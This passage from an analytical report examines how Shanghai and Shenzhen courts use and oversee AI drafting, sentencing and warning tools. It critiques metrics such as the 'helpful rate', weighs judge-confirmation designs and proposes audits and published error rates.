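The categories should help the court find the cause of a fault, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how common the fault is. Suppose judges send 30 reports from 3,000 uses of the tool for bank loans, and 10 reports from 200 uses for divorces. The rates are 1 per cent and 5 per cent, so the tool does worse on divorces. Judges also report only the mistakes they notice, which are less dangerous than the ones they miss.

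Testing before release could find the others. The supplier must simulate judges' daily work, though mainly to check that each chain of tasks runs properly. Judges can try a prompt on several past cases. For one tool, which reviews applications to freeze assets before a lawsuit, the high court ordered a test set of labelled cases, with people checking the labels. A similar set for the sentencing calculator would be more valuable, because a mistake there can add months to someone's prison sentence.

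The drafting tools also check their own drafts for logic and correct use of the law. This may catch a wrong date or a missing party. But if the same model writes and checks a draft, it may well miss its own legal mistakes.

### What does the helpful rate measure?

The court has a different way of checking its warning models. Judges mark each alert as helpful or unhelpful, and the supervision tender defines the helpful rate as follows:

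helpful rate = helpful responses / responses received

The formula leaves out every alert that nobody answered. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Alerts | Responses | Called helpful | Helpful rate | Confirmed helpful, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 16% |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 630 | 70% | 63% |

A court that ranked the two models by helpful rate would put model A first, but it knows much less about A than about B. A's true share of helpful alerts is 16 per cent if none of its 800 unanswered alerts was helpful, and 96 per cent if all of them were. For B, the same calculation gives a range of 63 to 73 per cent.

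A judge may also call an alert "helpful" because it reminded her of something she was going to do anyway, so that answer doesn't show that the model found a mistake. The more specific answers are better evidence, since one of them records that she checked the point and made a change. If only 40 of model A's alerts led to a change, then 4 per cent are known to have corrected anything.

The helpful rate doesn't count the problems a model misses. The people who build a model could even raise the rate by limiting the model to the most obvious cases, although it would then miss more mistakes. To estimate how many it misses, the court would have to read some files that produced no alert. Suppose 50,000 relevant cases passed model B without an alert, and staff read 500 of them at random and found five with the mistake. That would suggest about 500 missed mistakes in total, so the model found 630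 out of roughly 1,130, or 56 per cent. With only five mistakes in the sample, the real number of missed mistakes could easily be half or double the estimate, but even a rough estimate would be useful.

The reports on each model have some good features. A monthly graph of the helpful rate includes the numbers behind each point, so a reader can see when a rate of 100 per cent comes from only two responses. The reports also flag models that have sent no alerts for a long time. They show how much of the "unhelpful" feedback came from courts other than the one that built the model, which is useful because judges may not want to criticise their own colleagues' work. A language model then summarises the reasons judges gave, so the court would partly rely on one AI system to assess another.

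The reports also make the helpful rate matter to court leaders. Each court's report groups the models that court built by high, middling or low helpful rate, and the citywide report compares models similarly. Both include a "red flower list" that honours the best courts, departments or models. The tender doesn't give the criteria for the list, but most of the other figures in the reports count models, alerts or days, so the helpful rate is the obvious measure of quality.

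In one group of merged models, when several models flag the same case, the software lists their alerts from the highest helpful rate to the lowest. The group includes a model that flags sham lawsuits over car number plates and one that reminds judges about handling money a debtor has paid voluntarily. Suspicions of fraud often turn out to be wrong, so the fraud alert could easily end up below the payment reminder, even though missing a fraud would do far more harm.

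### Does it help if the judge has to confirm?

Shanghai's courts rely on human confirmation to keep AI in an assisting role. Whether that check works depends largely on what the judge sees first and what happens if she does nothing.

In one design in the case-assistance tender, the software tracks the case and the judge's actions on the system to infer the likely outcome. It matches this outcome with a draft it has already prepared, and the assistant asks the judge to confirm the conclusion. Once she settles on an outcome, she gets a link to the matching document and can edit it.

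This complies with the SPC's rule that AI may not decide for judges, since nothing happens until the judge chooses. She also seems to get a suitable draft if she chooses a different outcome, so disagreeing need not mean more typing. If she has already made up her mind, the software only saves her a search. The risk is that, if she is still undecided, she sees a probable result and a finished document for it before she has reached her own conclusion.

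A high confirmation rate would not show whether judges check the result. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100. Judges who approve everything would confirm all 100 results, while judges who catch three of the five errors would confirm 97. The rates differ by only three percentage points, though the second group prevented most of the wrong judgments. The court could learn more by giving judges training files in which some of the inferred outcomes are deliberately wrong and counting how many of those they reject.

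In the other design, a warning model checks the wording of a document before the software delivers it to the parties. If the model finds a risk, the software stops the delivery, suggests a correction and prompts the judge to choose between making the correction and sending the document as it is. If the judge does nothing for 24 hours, the software sends the document anyway. It also sends the document if the warning model has returned no result after two hours.

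The software therefore proceeds if the judge does not respond. An alert that reaches her at five o'clock on a Friday could expire on Saturday afternoon, unless the system counts only working hours, which the tender does not specify. Once the parties have the document, the court has to correct any errors formally, which the advance check was meant to avoid.

This default is defensible because parties need their documents on time, many warnings about wording are trivial, and a broken warning model should not hold up every delivery in the city. But the court could let only minor warnings expire and hold back any document with a possible mistake in the sentence or order. It could also pass unanswered alerts to another judge or a clerk.

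Other parts of the court's plans are more cautious. The same delivery tool needs the judge's agreement before it switches to post or public notice. Another tool checks whether a defence lawyer recently left a job at the court, and in the most serious cases it stops the case from going to a judge and alerts supervisors. When a language model extracts uncertain information, the supervision tender requires a judge to confirm it before the court sends it to the city's data centre. It is odd that the court needs a judge's confirmation to transfer this data, yet releases a document its own software has flagged if the judge does not respond.

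### What has Shenzhen done differently?

Shenzhen is the best comparison because its judges have used a language model in ordinary cases since 28 June 2024. Yicai (第一财经) contrasts Shenzhen's approach with Shanghai's, which started with correcting mistakes. Shenzhen's system helps judges at every stage from filing to enforcement, at first in civil and commercial cases and later in criminal and administrative ones.

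The system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues. It then suggests questions for the hearing, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasons for her to revise. In 2026 the courts added an AI agent that answers judges' questions using the case file.

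Liu Zhuang, the Hong Kong law professor who has followed the project, interviewed about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024. Many judges resisted the system at first, but most changed their minds after trying it. One experienced company-law judge said he might overlook details even in his own notes, but the AI did not miss them. Judges who handled small loans saw little use for it because their cases need little reasoning. Others thought it was weak on the most complex cases, though some company-law judges disagreed.

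Liu believes the system rarely invents facts or laws because it searches legal databases as it writes, and he reports that many judges agree. This is encouraging, but judges could not have told him about invented details they missed. He also argues that the software's job is easier in China because judges can't cite past cases in the reasons for their judgments. This overstates the restriction, since courts must respond in the judgment when a party relies on a guiding case.

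#### The April 2026 guidelines

On 21 April 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and several research institutes published guidelines on the use of AI. AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI* reports that they prohibit courts from using AI to issue judgments or final decisions, training it on unverified data, or adding components that lack adequate security and compliance checks. The guidelines also list "significant risks", including officials shifting responsibility, errors in interpreting the rules, departures from legal procedure and data leaks.

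The ban on AI judgments mostly repeats national policy. The rules on data and components add more, because an inspector can check them by asking for the training records or a component's test report. But if a judgment counts as verified once staff confirm it is genuine, the model can still learn from one that an appeal court later overturned.

#### How much did the system speed up the work?

According to AsiaNews, the court reported that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 (about 50 per cent) more than in 2024. The 2025 average was 261 above that of Guangdong, the surrounding province, and about twice the 2024 national average of 354. A judge working 250 days a year would have to handle about three cases a day.

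The report links the increase to the AI system, but it's impossible to tell from the figures alone how much of it the system caused. More people may have sued, or the courts may have changed how they divide work. The system was also already running in the second half of 2024, so the comparison is not between a year without it and a year with it.

The mix of cases could matter too. Suppose a simple case takes one hour and an ordinary case five:

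| Invented workload | Simple cases | Ordinary cases | Total cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 195 | 300 | 495 | 1,695 |
| 2025 | 507 | 237 | 744 | 1,692 |

This judge handles 249 more cases in the same number of hours, without working any faster. Nothing suggests that Shenzhen's cases changed this much. But small-loan cases can increase quickly, and judges told Liu the system helped least with them.

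Neither AsiaNews nor 第一财经 reports a comparison that separates the effect of AI from these other causes. They also don't give the software's error rates, or the share of judgments reversed on appeal before and after its introduction. Without those figures, the case numbers don't show whether judges saved time by typing less or by thinking less about each case. The second possibility is a concern at three cases a day, since the guidelines warn about officials shifting responsibility.

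#### The spread to other courts

The system's expansion offers a good chance to find out whether the checks work. The SPC has built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces have been trying them before they are introduced more widely. By June 2026, Shenzhen's own courts had used the system in more than 600,000 cases.

If the SPC chose at random which courts got the system first, it could compare their handling times and reversal rates with those of the courts still waiting. By a standard calculation, it would need about 3,800 appeals in each group to detect a rise in reversals from 2 to 3 per cent of appeals, and somewhat more because cases from the same court tend to be alike. That is a small number for China's courts. Reversal rates would not include mistakes that nobody appealed, so the SPC should also have experienced judges read a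 sample of the judgments that were not appealed.

Results from Shenzhen may not apply elsewhere. According to AsiaNews, other cities may lack staff with both legal and technical skills, and courts have no uniform national standards to follow. Liu says courts in central and western China often have fewer cases per judge and weaker equipment, and he questions whether the computing cost would be worthwhile there. A deputy court president in Shenzhen worried that judges who are good with AI would pull further ahead of those who are not. If courts compared judges by the number of cases they closed, slower judges would have a strong reason to accept drafts without reading them properly.

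### Would other checks do better?

Wu and Lin propose a simple safeguard in which judges record their own view before they see the software's. Shenzhen has tried part of this by having the judge decide before the system drafts her reasons. But she may already have read the system's summary of the facts and its list of issues, and if the summary left out a payment, her own view will contain the same mistake.

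Recording the first view would also let a court measure anchoring:

shift = (final sentence − first view) / (suggested sentence − first view)

Shanghai could test fairly easily how much judges rely on the suggested sentence by hiding it until the judge had entered her own. If she first entered 14 months, saw a suggestion of 20 and imposed 17, she would have moved 50 per cent of the way towards the suggestion. One case proves little, because the suggestion may have reminded her of something relevant. But if judges moved just as far towards deliberately wrong suggestions in training files, the court would know that they trusted the number too much. The court would have to keep judges' first entries from their superiors, or judges might enter a safe number instead of their real opinion. The method also can't catch a mistake that the judge and the software both make.

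An independent audit could find faults that no single judge would notice. For example, an auditor could take 500 criminal files, change only whether the defendant has a job, and see whether the suggested sentences change. The auditor could also count the relevant cases that score just below the matching threshold. At one of the SPC's 2026 consultation meetings, a participant asked for an objective evaluation of systems after they are introduced, which comes close to an audit.

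The outside checks that Shanghai has ordered so far cover engineering and security. The case-assistance tender lets a project supervisor inspect the quality and safety of the engineering, within limits set by the court, and the supervision tender requires the system to pass a security assessment. These checks can find a data leak or an unstable program, but not an error in sentencing. To find such errors, an auditor would need access to the model and the files. Preferably, someone other than the court or the supplier would choose and pay the auditor.

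China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) reports that Wu Jinshui, president of the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court, told a seminar in September 2026 that courts should ensure "algorithmic transparency, data security and risk control". At the same seminar, Huang Meiling of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on private law, said parties should be told what part AI played in their case and be able to challenge unreliable output. Her proposal would help catch errors that auditors might miss, because the parties know the facts of their own case.

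Ethics review has the clearest official support of the proposals. The SPC called for it in 2022, and in 2026 another participant in its meetings wanted ethical tests before a system starts. The acceptance terms in the case-assistance tender don't mention an ethics review. Reviewers could judge some functions from the written plan alone. They might ask why a judge needs a label for a party's petition risk, or why a sentencing tool should predict public reaction. They would be much less likely to find that the tool misses one surrender in 20, since that takes testing. A court therefore can't use an ethics review as a substitute for an audit, or an audit as a substitute for an ethics review.

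Published error rates would help judges decide how far to trust each tool. The nearest existing proposal is Zheng Xi's call for a technical standard with an error tolerance, which would require someone to measure the errors. The SPC's rule that users should know a product's limits also gives some support to publishing error rates. The Shenzhen court has published how many cases its judges handle, but that doesn't measure errors. Shanghai's helpful rate doesn't count errors either, and it goes into internal reports.

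A single average error rate could mislead, however. Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 1 per cent of 950 ordinary cases and 20 per cent of 50 unusual ones. Its overall error rate would be about 2 per cent, and a judge who relied on that figure in an unusual case would trust the tool far too much. The court should publish separate error rates for each task and type of case, and measure them again after every model update.

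Outside researchers have had some access, mostly by arrangement with the institutions they study. Wu and Lin used exclusive data from Shanghai's procuratorate, and Liu has kept in close contact with the judges and developers he interviewed in Shenzhen. Both produced useful criticism, but other researchers can't easily check results that rest on data only one team has seen.

Liu wants courts to publish all their judgments online. In his interview with 第一财经, he described public scrutiny as the key to public trust. The number of judgments published each year fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then recovered to almost 11 million in 2025. A fuller national database opened in January 2024, but only court staff can use it. Researchers could use published judgments to look for unusual changes in sentencing after a court introduced a tool, but missing judgments make this harder,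 especially if courts leave out sensitive or embarrassing cases.

Even a complete collection of judgments would not show what the software had suggested, because judgments don't have to mention it. Researchers would need anonymised logs of each suggestion, the judge's response and the result of any appeal. The courts' systems already record much of this, so the main obstacle is getting permission to use the records.
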